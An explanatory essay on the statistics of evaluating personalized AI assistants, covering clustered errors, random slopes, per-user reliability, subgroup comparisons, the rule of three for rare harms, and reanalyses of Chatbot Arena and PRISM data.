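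A clustered standard error is less reliable when there are few users, because it estimates the differences between users from those few. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that makes many variants of each school math problem from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored the same model on them. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates.

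With ten templates, 95% intervals that ignored the clusters contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, which is still too low. Qiu also drew 40 tasks at a time from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories. When the tasks came from two repositories, resampling repositories gave intervals that contained the true score 53% of the time. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, the intervals never contained the true score, because it is impossible to estimate how much repositories differ from only one.

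*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for clustered standard errors. It says that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests at the 5% level produce false positives 8 to 12% of the time. When each user has the same number of items, using the t distribution corrects for these excess false positives if users' averages roughly follow a bell curve. That is a strong assumption for personalization, where a few users may gain a lot and most may gain nothing.

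Qiu estimated the intraclass correlation from other data and widened the ordinary intervals accordingly, which brought coverage on the same concentrated samples to between 93 and 98%. Earlier results were also useful for planning. For samples from two or more repositories, ten systems' published results on SWE-bench Verified predicted to within 3% how much concentrating the tasks in a few repositories would increase the error for a typical new system.

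A developer could also take the user variance from an earlier, larger study of the same kind of personalization. But Qiu found that the correlation differed considerably between systems, so a figure from an experiment with chat memories may be wrong for a personalized tutor. Small pilots are unreliable too. If 20 users' averages have an SD of 10 points, the true SD could plausibly be from 7.6 to 14.6, and the minimum number of users for a benefit of 2 points would be between about 113 and 418.

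### When users prefer different systems

Many researchers analyze the original ratings with a mixed-effects model instead of subtracting them first. The model often includes a random intercept for each user, which lets some people rate everything higher than others do. Schielzeth and Forstmeier (2009) showed in *Conclusions beyond support* that this intercept alone does not account for repeated judgments from the same person when individuals differ in their response to the treatment. They described the belief that it does as widespread.

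A random intercept represents a user's leniency, which already cancels out when the user rates both systems. The average benefit is uncertain because some users prefer one system and some prefer the other, so the model needs a random slope, which gives each user their own difference between the systems. Without it, a user's 50 judgments in favor of memory count as 50 separate pieces of evidence that memory helps people in general. In the nested example with 20 users, a model with only random intercepts for users and prompts would give a standard error of about 1.0, the same as ignoring the clusters. Adding the random slope gives the correct 2.4.

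*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) explains the problem using an example with seven cats. Over four weeks, the cats eat 56 meals from two recipes, and on average they eat more of the second. A researcher who treats the meals as independent gets a p-value of 0.09. A random intercept can represent how some cats eat more than others. But a cat may also like one recipe better, so only seven cats provide evidence about what cats in general prefer.

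Barr and colleagues also simulated experiments in which the treatment's effect averaged zero but varied across people and items. Models with only random intercepts produced a significant effect in 44% of experiments with 12 items and 50% of those with 24. Models with all the appropriate random slopes did so in about 6%.

This mistake can appear even in careful advice on evaluating language models. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six language models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. An intercept for each subject made little difference to the comparison between models. Adding an intercept for each question reduced the standard error of a difference from 0.0157 to 0.0130, because it accounted for all the models answering the same questions. The recommended statistical model includes both intercepts but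 has no term for one language model being better at law and another at physics. If users took the place of subjects, the statistical model would understate the standard error whenever users differ in which system they prefer.

*How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes*, a paper on eye movements, points out that models with every possible slope can lose power when the variances are very small, and that they often fail to fit. Barr and colleagues tested the least favorable case, in which people did not differ in their response, and found only a minor loss of power. In a personalization evaluation, the slope for users should stay in the model, since differences between users are the reason for personalizing. If the model fails to fit, nested data still allow the simpler analysis of each user's average benefit.

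### Is a small panel enough during development?

A team that tests a new version every week can't recruit 200 people each time, so it might reasonably keep a panel of 20 users and compare every version on them. In *Small is beautiful*, Smith and Little (2018) defend studying a few people intensively, arguing that larger samples won't make up for weak measurement in psychology. Careful measurement matters in personalization too, because single judgments are so noisy.

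Some effects can be detected clearly in a few people. Baker and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which people responded 51 milliseconds more slowly when a cue had directed their attention to the wrong side. The true effect had an SD of 41 milliseconds across people, so nearly everyone showed it. Eight people with more than 50 trials each gave 80% power, which is close to the minimum of seven given by the formula with its small-sample correction. In a gambling task where the average effect was small compared with the differences between people, increasing trials per person from 40 to 100 helped little with a sample of 200. An average benefit of a few points among users who disagree about which response is better is more like the effect in the gambling task than the one in the attention experiment.

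A panel is still useful if the team claims only that a version is better for the panel's own users. Those users are then fixed, so U/n_u drops out of the error. In the nested example, an evaluation with 20 users and 50 items each can detect an average benefit of 2.7 points for those users, compared with about 7 points for users in general. A panel also works well for comparing two nearly identical versions. U is then the variance across users in the difference between the two versions, which may be tiny if the only change is a fix to memory search. If that difference has an SD of 2 points across users, U/n_u is only 0.2 with 20 users.

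The risk grows when the team picks the best of many versions. Suppose it tests ten versions that are equally good for the population, and users' reactions to each version are unrelated to their reactions to the others. With the variances from the example, the winner will on average seem 3.7 points better than it is. New prompts for the same 20 people would remove only a small part of this overestimate, because most of it comes from the winner happening to suit those people. The team can keep using the panel to choose between versions, but it needs new users to estimate the winner's benefit, and at least 196 of them if the SD is 10 and a benefit of 2 points matters.

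## Claims about individual users and about the share who benefit

A developer who can collect 1,000 judgments learns more about the average user from 200 people with five judgments each than from 20 people with 50 each. The second design is better for claims about particular users, because the average of one user's five judgments is just as noisy in a study of 20,000 users as in a study of 20. A claim about the share of users who benefit needs many users to represent the population and a way to tell real gains and losses from noise.

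### How far to trust one user's average

The reliability of a user's average is the generalizability coefficient with users as the object of measurement. In a nested design, both the item variance (I) and the remainder variance (R) count as noise:

reliability = U / (U + (I + R)/n_i)

Item variance counts because a user who happens to bring easy queries gets a higher average than one who doesn't. With the illustrative components used for the average benefit (U = 100, I = 25, R = 900), the results are:

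| Items per user | Typical error in a user's average (points) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.4 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 13.6 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.52 |
| 37 | 5.0 | 0.80 |
| 84 | 3.3 | 0.90 |

With these components, Kirk and colleagues' four trials per person would give a reliability of 0.30. Their participants chatted with the models for at least two minutes before rating them, so their ratings may be less noisy than judgments of single responses. Even so, a design with 530 people and four trials each is suited to measuring averages and gives little information about any one participant.

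Reliability describes how well a study separates users from one another. But to show that one particular person benefits, a study must find a benefit that is large relative to the noise in that person's own scores. Under the 2.8-standard-error rule, detecting a true benefit of 10 points takes 73 items from that person, and detecting one of 5 points takes about 290.

### Apparent losers

Suppose that every user gains exactly 2 points from memory, and that the noise is as before. After five items each, the users' averages have a standard deviation of 13.6 around 2, so about 44% of them fall below zero. A chart of these averages would seem to show that memory helps some users and hurts others, although no one is worse off. With 50 items each, 32% of users would still appear to be worse off, and reducing that share to 5% would take more than 600 items per user.

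Now suppose that the average gain is still 2 points but true benefits are normally distributed with an SD of 10. Then 42% of users actually lose, and 45% have a negative average after five items. The proportion of apparent losers is therefore almost the same whether no users lose or 42% do, and detecting the difference would take thousands of users.

Medical researchers have made this mistake with "responders" to a drug. *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* illustrates it with a simulated trial in which 30 patients receive an antidepressant or a placebo, and the drug group does 2 points better on a depression scale. Someone looking only at the drug group could rank its patients and conclude that the drug worked for some and failed for others. But outcomes also vary in the placebo group, where the drug can't be the cause. *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation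 of clinical benefits of treatments*, on Alzheimer's drugs, adds that a trivial benefit can push borderline patients past the threshold that defines a responder, so the number of responders rises even if no one improves much.

The remedy is to repeat the comparison within the same person. *Response heterogeneity* recommends giving each patient both the drug and the placebo more than once, but notes that such trials are rare because they are long and expensive. *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* is one of the few. Each patient takes four blood-pressure drugs in turn and then repeats two of them, which shows whether the better drug for that patient is still better the second time. A chatbot evaluator can repeat a comparison in a minute or two, so there is less reason to leave it out.

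### Shrinkage

Suppose that the average benefit across users is 2 points and Ben's average over five items is −12. Taking −12 at face value ignores the fact that extreme averages usually owe something to bad luck. A shrinkage estimate moves each user's average toward the overall mean, by more when the average is less reliable:

estimate for a user = overall mean + reliability × (user's average − overall mean)

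For Ben this gives 2 + 0.35 × (−14), or −2.9 points. The remaining uncertainty has an SD of about 8 points, so there is about a 64% chance that memory really makes things worse for him. If his average had been −12 after 37 items, the estimate would be −9.2 points and the chance of harm would be 98%. Both calculations assume that true benefits and noise follow bell curves.

Fradkin and colleagues use the same idea in a simulated assistant that learns a user's tastes. The assistant starts with the average user's tastes as its estimate for a new user and revises that estimate after each choice the user makes. Ten choices closed 29% of the gap between serving the average user's favorite response and serving the user's own favorite, and 40 choices closed 58%.

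### Estimating the share who benefit

Shrinkage improves the estimate of each user's benefit, but counting the shrunken estimates above zero gives the wrong share of users who benefit, because those estimates are less spread out than the true benefits. Raw averages are more spread out than the true benefits. The next table compares the share above zero under each method with the true share after five items per user, assuming that the evaluator knows the mean and the variances.

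| True benefits | Users who truly benefit | Raw average above zero | Shrunken estimate above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains 2 | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Mean 2, SD 10 | 58% | 55% | 63% |
| Mean 10, SD 10 | 84% | 72% | 95% |

A better method estimates the distribution of true benefits without classifying each user as helped or harmed. As in a G study, the evaluator subtracts the variance due to noise from the variance of the users' averages. If the variance of the averages is 285 and noise contributes 925/5 = 185, the estimate of U is 100, so the SD of true benefit is 10 points. If the mean benefit is 2 points and benefits follow a bell curve, 58% of users benefit. The method needs at least two items per user, and preferably two sessions.

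This estimate depends heavily on the assumption of a bell curve. Suppose that a tenth of users gain 32 points and everyone else loses 1.3. The mean is again 2 and the SD is again 10, so the method would still report that 58% benefit when the true figure is 10%. With 400 users, the users' averages would be visibly lopsided even after five items each, which would give the evaluator some warning, but with 50 users the lopsidedness could easily be mistaken for chance. An evaluator who doesn't want to assume a shape has to collect enough items per user to see the actual one.

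The number of users sets a limit even if every user's true benefit is known exactly. For a share p,

standard error of the share = √(p × (1 − p) / number of users)

If 60% of the people in a study benefit, the standard error of that share is 6.9 percentage points with 50 users and 2.4 with 400. The 95% interval is about 46% to 74% with 50 users and 55% to 65% with 400, so only the larger study supports the claim that most users benefit. Noise widens these intervals. With five items per user, a mean of 2 and an SD of 10, the bell-curve method's standard error is about 10 points with 50 users and 3.4 with 400.

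The share of judgments that favor personalization is also different from the share of users who benefit from it. If users prefer the personalized response in 60% of comparisons, every user may prefer it six times out of ten, or 60% of users may always prefer it and the rest never. In the first case everyone benefits on balance, and in the second 40% of users would be better off without it.

### The rankings of 115 Arena users

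The best-known claim about individual chatbot users comes from a study by Gârbacea and colleagues of the 115 Arena users with at least 25 votes. They used the *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), which contains 33,000 votes on 20 models and came from LMSYS, the group that ran Arena. For each user, they ranked the models from that person's votes alone and correlated that ranking with the one from everybody's votes, leaving out models the person had never seen.

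They ranked the models in two ways. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, every model starts with the same rating and takes points from the models it beats, with more points for beating a stronger one. The Bradley-Terry model looks at all the votes together and finds the strengths that make them most probable, where

chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

The average correlation between personal and overall rankings was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry. For 57% of users, the Bradley-Terry correlation was below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues take this to mean that many people's preferences among models bear little resemblance to the consensus. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, cites this result as evidence that human rankings depend on who votes.

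With 59 queries per user on average and two models per query, a typical user saw each of the 20 models about six times. A ranking based on so few results per model would differ from the overall ranking by chance alone.

### What noise alone would produce

Elo ratings can help estimate how low the correlation would be if all 115 people agreed completely about which models are better. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) rates 20 models, from 826 for LLaMA-13B to 1227 for GPT-4. If these ratings held for everyone, GPT-4 would win about 78% of its battles against randomly chosen rivals and LLaMA-13B would win about 27%. The win rates of all 20 models would have a standard deviation of about 0.14.

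A single battle, scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, has a variance of about 0.23. With n battles per model, the reliability of one user's win rates is 0.14² / (0.14² + 0.23/n). The overall ranking rests on thousands of battles per model and has almost no noise, so the expected correlation between the user's win rates and the overall ranking is the square root of the reliability. For n = 5.9, the reliability is 0.33 and the correlation is 0.58.

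None of these figures is in the paper. The last column assumes that a third of votes are ties, each counted as half a win for each model. Ties and "both bad" votes make up roughly that share of later Arena data.

| Votes by the user | Battles per model | Correlation if all users agree, no ties | With a third ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 59 | 5.9 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 380 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

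A few very active voters raise the average number of votes, so most of the 115 people probably fall between the first two rows. Noise alone would then produce an average correlation between 0.5 and 0.6. The observed average of 0.43 is not much lower. If only noise made the observed correlation lower than the true one, people's true rankings would have an average correlation of nearly 0.8 with the overall ranking.

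Elo also adds some noise because its ratings depend on the order in which the votes arrive, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *am-ELO*. They shuffled the votes 1,000 times and averaged the results, a step that Gârbacea and colleagues don't mention.

Gârbacea and colleagues report a 95% interval for the average Elo correlation, from 0.39 to 0.48, and a test showing that the average is above zero. The interval describes how much the average would vary with a different sample of 115 users. It doesn't account for the noise from having only 59 votes per user, and adding users with 59 votes each would only narrow the interval around the same noisy figure. Supporting a claim that personal rankings diverge requires comparing the average with the 0.5 to 0.6 that agreement would produce, rather than with zero.

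### Why the Bradley-Terry figure is so low

Noise of this kind can't explain an average correlation of 0.04. Real disagreement can't easily explain it either, because the Elo rankings come from the same votes. If people's votes were unrelated to the overall ranking, their Elo correlations would also average about zero. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Elo hides the disagreement by smoothing each person's ranking toward the aggregate. But they describe a personal Elo rating as using only that person's votes and starting every model out equal, so it contains no information about the aggregate to smooth toward.

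Another analysis of the same dataset also makes the low figure hard to believe. Liu and colleagues fitted one ranking to all 42 users with at least 50 votes. Given a battle a model won and one it lost, the shared ranking gave the model better odds in the win about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Allowing some users to follow the ranking more closely than others raised this to 76%. The shared ranking therefore predicts these very active users' votes fairly well, but the method can't detect users who put the models in a different order, so it doesn't show that everyone agrees.

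The most likely explanation is that the Bradley-Terry estimates broke down on so few votes. If a model has won all its battles, its estimated strength has no finite value, because a higher strength always fits the votes better. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states that the estimates exist and are unique if and only if a chain of wins leads from every model to every other, such as A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. If all users agree and each model has six battles without ties, about four in five users have at least one model that won or lost all its battles. Ties reduce the problem, since each counts as half a win for both sides, but almost every user with only 25 votes would still have such a model.

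These runaway estimates would distort the rankings, but the correlation would probably stay well above 0.04, because an undefeated model goes to the top, which is often about where it belongs. The software may have distorted the rankings further by discarding votes. Gârbacea and colleagues used the Arena team's published code but don't specify the version. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), a blog post, reproduces one version that builds separate tables of wins, losses and ties and skips any pair of models with a missing entry. If a user has ever declared a tie, this code keeps the votes on a pair only if each model has beaten, lost to and tied with the other on each side of the screen. A pair therefore needs at least six votes, and the typical user saw each model only six times.

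If run unchanged, this version would discard nearly all of a typical user's votes and often leave nothing to analyze. The paper reports results for all 115 users, so it may have used a different version or adapted this one. The cause of the 0.04 is therefore uncertain, and the figure is poor evidence about people's preferences until someone rules out the software as the cause.

### Checks that would settle it

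The quickest check is a simulation in which all users share the same preferences. It keeps each user's actual battles in order but draws each winner at random from the odds implied by the overall ranking. Running the original code on these simulated votes would show what correlations noise and the software can produce without any differences in taste. If the Bradley-Terry correlation still came out near 0.04, the published figure would not be evidence about users' tastes.

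A second check splits each user's votes at random into two halves and ranks the models from each half. If the two rankings correlate at r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the full ranking as 2r/(1 + r). *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot responses, checks its human preference scores this way, averaging over 100 random splits. For a user with 59 votes who shares the consensus, the two rankings should correlate at about 0.20. The full ranking then has a reliability of 0.33, and its correlation with the consensus should again be 0.58.

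Low ceilings like this are common when data are sparse. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), measurements of how strongly ideology divides people on 21 questions correlated at just 0.35 between two halves of the human sample. Even a perfect prediction would therefore be expected to correlate at only about 0.59 with either half. A language model's predictions correlated at 0.47 with the answers of half the respondents.

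Comparing split halves also directly tests whether people's tastes differ. If tastes are the same, half of Ana's votes should predict her other half no better than they predict half of Ben's. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) used this reasoning to study which questions language models start getting wrong when irrelevant text comes first. On one benchmark, the split-half correlation within a model averaged 0.73, while the correlations between models were close to zero. Noise couldn't explain that difference, so the models had different weaknesses. Nobody has published the equivalent comparison for the Arena users, although the dataset contains the anonymized user IDs it requires.

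Another result in the paper suggests that the personal rankings are more than noise. A neural network given each user's topics and writing style predicted that user's Elo ratings with 35% less error than predicting the average ratings for everyone. Topics and writing style should not predict noise. But the test covered only 18 users, and Gârbacea and colleagues chose the network's design by its performance on those same 18, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be for new users.

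Even a clear difference between people's rankings would not show that their tastes differ. Someone who asks mostly about code may rank the models differently from someone who asks for poems, yet each might agree with the other's votes on the other's prompts. The reason for the difference hardly matters if the aim is to recommend a model to each of them. To find out whether taste is the reason, an evaluator would have to give several users the same prompts and responses, and ask them to vote again on another day. Arena did neither systematically. The pooled votes do suggest that tastes differ, and in the simulations by Fradkin and colleagues, 53% of users had a best single model that was different from the best one for the average user. But we can't tell from that estimate which real users make up the 53%.

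## Claims about groups of users and about rare harms

Suppose that 2% of an assistant's users rely on a screen reader, software that reads text aloud and makes wide tables tedious. If the assistant learns that someone likes figures and starts adding tables, it may serve these users worse while the average benefit hardly changes. A developer who worries about this might want at least one such user in the test, an estimate of how much they benefit, or evidence that they benefit less than everyone else. These aims require very different samples:

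| Aim for a group that makes up 2% of users | Users in a random sample | Expected members of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of including at least one member | 149 | 3 |
| 95% chance of including at least ten | About 780 | 16 |
| Detect an average benefit of 2 points in the group | 9,800 | 196 |
| Detect a difference of 2 points between the group and everyone else | 10,000 | 200 |

The first two rows depend only on the luck of the draw. Each randomly drawn user has a 98% chance of not belonging to the group, so

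chance of including at least one member = 1 − (1 − group's share of users)^(number of users)

If 2% of users rely on screen readers, a random sample of 50 users has a 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%, chance of including at least one of them, so more than a third of studies of that size would include none. One such user is enough to discover that screen-reader users have to listen to forty table cells before they hear the answer. But one person's average is noisy and may not be typical, so it is weak evidence of how much the group gains.

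The last two rows assume that true benefits have an SD of 10 points within each group and that the study measures them without noise, so real studies need more users. The precision of a group's average depends on how many of its members take part, however large the rest of the sample is. Detecting an average benefit of 2 points among screen-reader users takes at least 196 of them, as in any other population, and a random sample needs about 9,800 users to include that many. Recruiting them separately, a form of stratified sampling, would require only 196.

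### Comparing two groups

Even when two groups are equally large, detecting a difference between them takes four times as many users as detecting an average benefit of the same size. Let s be the SD of benefit across users and n the total number of users. The average benefit across all users has a standard error of s/√n. Each group has n/2 users, so its average has an error variance of 2s²/n. The variance of the difference between the two averages is the sum of their variances, 4s²/n, so its standard error is 2s/√n. This is twice the standard error of the overall average, and halving a standard error takes four times as many users.

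The statistician Andrew Gelman works through three cases in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). The table scales them to an average benefit of 2 points with an SD of 10, which 196 users are enough to detect.

| Benefit in the two halves (points) | Difference | Users needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 1.5 | 1 | 3,136 |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 784 |
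| 4 and 0 | 4 | 196 |

Gelman considers the first case a reasonable default, because most effects vary somewhat between groups without disappearing in any of them. In that case, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has a 10% chance of detecting the difference between groups. The estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times the true difference, because an accurate estimate would be too small to reach significance.

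Some readers of the post objected to the default. One pointed out that a cancer drug may work only in tumors with a certain genetic trait, and Gelman accepts that such exceptions exist. The effect of tables on people with and without screen readers could be another exception, since there is a specific reason to expect one group to benefit and the other to lose out. A developer without such a reason should plan for a small difference.

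A common shortcut is to test each group separately and compare which gains are significant. Suppose 392 people take part, half of them under 40. The younger half gains 1.8 points on average, which is significant, and the older half gains 1.0, which is not. The difference between these gains is 0.8 points with a standard error of 1.0, so the study provides almost no evidence that age matters and doesn't support a claim that personalization helps younger users but not older ones. Medical researchers often leave out this direct comparison. *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power* (Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues, 2013) cites reviews of clinical trials in which the share reporting a formal test of the difference ranged from 6% to 43%, depending on the years covered.

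Reichmann and colleagues also show how many more users a study needs when its groups are unequal in size. If one group makes up a share p of the sample, the error variance of the difference between groups is proportional to 1/(p × (1 − p)). Detecting a difference of 2 points takes 784 users if the groups are equal, 1,225 if the smaller one makes up 20% of the sample, and 2,178 if it makes up 10%. A study can therefore end up with too few users if the developer overestimates the smaller group's share. If the developer recruits enough users for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a group of 25%, but only 10% turn out to belong to it, the chance falls to 49% (a calculation not in the paper).

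In the simulations by Reichmann and colleagues, fixing the number of people from each group in advance kept the chance at 80%. But researchers then have to turn volunteers away once their group is full, and the sample as a whole may no longer resemble the population.

### When nobody in the study came to harm

A study can't prove that a system harms no one, but it can limit how common a harm could be. Suppose the harm is that the assistant mentions a user's illness in an email to that user's employer, and it happens to none of the n people in a study. If a share h of all users would suffer this harm, the chance of finding no case among n users is (1 − h)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of h at which this chance falls to 5%:

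(1 − h)^n = 0.05

h = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. The upper limit is about 6% with 50 users and 0.2% with 1,500. The same calculation gives the sample size needed to include a small group. A sample of 149 users has a 95% chance of containing a member of a 2% group, so if it contains no harmed user, the harmed group is probably smaller than 2%.

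Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with an operation, and restricted it to samples of more than 30. For an assistant with a million users, 0.2% is 2,000 people. Lowering the limit to one user in 10,000 would take 30,000 participants with no cases. With 50 users, a single case raises the limit to about 9%.

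The limit is an upper bound, not an estimate of how common the harm is. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review for drug-safety specialists, notes that using the rule to assign frequencies to side effects can make some seem more common than they are. The review also applies the rule within subgroups. A study of 1,500 users would include about 30 who rely on a screen reader. If none of the 1,500 is harmed, the limit is 0.2% for users in general but about 10% for screen-reader users.

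More prompts per user do not lower the limit of 3/n. If 50 users enter 50 prompts each without incident, the limit on the share of users harmed is still 6%. Dividing 3 by all 2,500 prompts gives 0.12%, but those prompts came from only 50 people, who may not have included anyone whose illness the assistant would disclose.

The number of prompts per user matters because the rule assumes that the study would detect the harm in every user prone to it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study with no events looked for them, and for how long. Suppose the harm occurs on one in a hundred prompts from a vulnerable user. Five prompts would reveal it in only 5% of vulnerable users. A study of 50 users with five prompts each would find nothing 8% of the time even if every user were vulnerable, so a finding of no harm would put no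 useful upper limit on the share of vulnerable users. With 50 prompts each, that limit is about 15%, and with 300 it is close to 6%. More prompts per user bring the limit closer to 3/n, but lowering it further requires more users.

The rule works for events that an evaluator can recognize when they happen, but not for the claim that few users lose more than 5 points on average, because testing that claim requires separating true losses from noise.

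### Who chooses the model in PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tested how the choice of participants affects everyone else. PRISM covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries, all English-speaking members of Prolific. The researchers recruited 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States to match each country's census by age, ethnicity and gender. They chose 300 because it was the minimum for a guarantee of representativeness, but the samples were still somewhat skewed. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 national studies with quotas that gave each region a similar number of participants.

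A sample of 300 is almost certain to include someone from a 2% group, but on average it includes only six, and the standard error of their average benefit would be about 4 points if the SD is 10. Comparing the British and American samples with each other could reveal a difference of about 2.3 points. (These calculations are not in the paper, which did not test personalized responses.)

In one analysis, Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 people at random and ranked PRISM's 21 language models from their ratings. The order of the top ten models changed so much from one draw to the next that they came out nearly tied. Each sample of 100 people included only about 14 comparisons between any two models. The rankings also varied by region, with Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa than overall and Llama 7B seven places lower in Asia. Some of these shifts may be noise, since a regional ranking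 uses far fewer people than the full one.

Another analysis treated samples of participants as panels that choose one model for everybody. It had four steps:

1. Draw a panel at random. Four kinds of panel had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a country's representative sample. Three others had 100 people who were all male, all white or all aged 45 and over.
2. Give the panel the model that its members rated highest on average.
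3. Calculate how that model suits the country's whole sample, and separately its non-male, non-white and under-45 participants. One measure was the average rating, and another was how often people preferred the model when they saw it.
4. Repeat with new panels and compare the distributions of results.

Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that suited the population badly. To see why, suppose people rate one model 5 points higher than another on average, and the difference has an SD of 25 points across people. A panel of ten would choose the worse model 26% of the time, and a panel of 100 would do so 2% of the time. In PRISM, the effective panels were smaller than their nominal size, because only about 63 people in a sample of 100 had rated any given model.

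The make-up of the panel also affected which models were chosen. In the American sample, all-male panels chose models that were worse for the population than those chosen by mixed panels of the same size. All-white panels chose models with higher average ratings in the population than representative panels did, but non-white participants were worse off. This can happen whenever a majority's total gain outweighs a minority's total loss. If four fifths of people gain 2 points each from switching models and the rest lose 5 each, the average rises by 0.6.

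No model was the favorite in more than 45% of the American conversations in which it appeared. Kirk and colleagues conclude that a single model shouldn't be expected to satisfy everyone. But the figure is weak evidence of differences in taste, because with four responses on the screen, noise alone would make each model the favorite about 25% of the time if all were equally good.

The study also can't separate people's tastes from their topics, since groups may have favored different models because they asked about different things. With no more than about 300 people per country, some of the differences between groups may be due to chance in who took part. The panels chose among finished models from 2023, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose instructions limited responses to 50 words, and no one trained a model on a panel's feedback. Which model won hardly matters now, but the effect of panel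 size follows from sampling, so it applies equally to newer models.

### Users whose preferences are rare

Personalization should help people whose preferences differ from the majority's, since one model for everyone is least likely to suit them. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu et al., 2025) tested this with reward models, which predict which of two responses a person would prefer. The paper compared eight methods on three datasets. One contained the choices of five real people who judged summaries of Reddit posts. The other two were synthetic, with six and eight users.

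A user counted as a minority user if they agreed with the majority vote on fewer than half of the response pairs. Only one dataset, Personal-LLM, clearly contained such a user. Its eight users are existing reward models, and the eighth agreed with the majority 33% of the time.

A reward model trained on everyone's choices together failed to predict this user's preferences, while a separate model for each user preserved them. The method with the best average accuracy on all three datasets, which combines shared training with an individual component, preserved them only partly. Choosing a method by its average accuracy would therefore have served the minority user less well than using separate models. But although the dataset has 333,000 samples, this finding comes from a single simulated user, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

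Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, found the same pattern with newer methods. They divided the users in Personal-LLM by how common their preferences were and measured how often each method predicted their choices correctly:

| Method | All users | Users with common preferences | Users with rare preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 83.2% | 87.9% | 56.7% |
| GPO, which learns from a few examples per user | 80.6% | 88.8% | 34.0% |
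| P-RLHF, which adds an individual component | 86.5% | 89.3% | 70.3% |
| PAFO, which first trains a separate model for each preference group | 88.7% | 91.1% | 75.0% |

Accuracy for users with common preferences varies by about 3 percentage points across these methods, while accuracy for users with rare preferences varies by 41. The overall average shows little of this variation because users with rare preferences contribute only about 15% of it (calculated from the results). GPO's predictions for these users were worse than chance, probably because it had learned the majority's preferences and applied them to everyone.

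Dong and colleagues also looked for side effects by taking a reward model that already favored safe, well-reasoned responses and training it further on individual users' preferences. Its safety and reasoning scores on RewardBench, a test for reward models, fell by up to 20% after training on the synthetic users but hardly changed after training on the Reddit annotators. The synthetic users disagreed more with one another, so the model had more to adapt to. RewardBench measures only the reward model's judgments, but an assistant that learned from such a model could become less safe while its user remained satisfied.

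Benefit scores would not reveal this, so a personalized system needs a separate safety test. That test also needs enough users, because each user in effect has a different version of the system. Running ten thousand safety prompts on one user's version measures safety only for that user. To claim that fewer than 2% of users have an unsafe version, a developer would have to test the versions of about 149 randomly chosen users and find none unsafe.

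### Do demographic groups matter?

Many researchers who check for unequal treatment divide users by age, gender or ethnicity. One objection is that these categories are weak predictors of what any particular person likes. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), named after the mistake of inferring an individual's behavior from a group average, describes a model that predicted how individual people would label toxic comments. Adding components for each person's demographic groups did not significantly improve the predictions. Demographics were also a poor basis for adapting a chatbot in Kirk and colleagues' follow-up to PRISM. Participants gave the chatbot an average rating of 52 when its instructions described their demographics and 59 when the instructions also summarized their preferences.

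The objection is sound as advice on how to personalize, but it doesn't show that a system serves groups equally. Suppose half of all users gain 4 points on average, the other half gain nothing on average, and the SD of benefit across all users is 10. Group membership then accounts for 4 of the 100 units of variance. Knowing someone's group reduces uncertainty about their benefit only from 10 points to 9.8, which is too little to help a system adapt to individuals. Yet one group receives the entire average benefit, which a developer would surely want to know.

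Groups may also use an assistant differently. Kirk and colleagues tested many links between identity and topic in PRISM, and 11% were significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Older participants asked more often about travel and elections, and women and non-binary people asked more often about gender. A memory feature that works well for travel would therefore benefit older users more, even if people of all ages had the same tastes.

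The assistant can also respond differently to different groups. In *Prompt Fairness*, Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025) varied the phrasing of the same questions to reflect how different groups might ask them. Responses for some groups varied more and differed more from other groups' responses. The study measured how much responses differed, not how good they were, so a large difference doesn't by itself show that anyone receives worse service.

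Such results can also depend on which cue signals the user's group. A name, an explicit statement and a chat history can all indicate that the user is a woman. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) reports that average responses for a given attribute were similar across such cues, but that the disparities between groups changed with the cue. A test that uses only one cue therefore has a sample size of one for cues, and adding more invented users with the same cue doesn't increase it.

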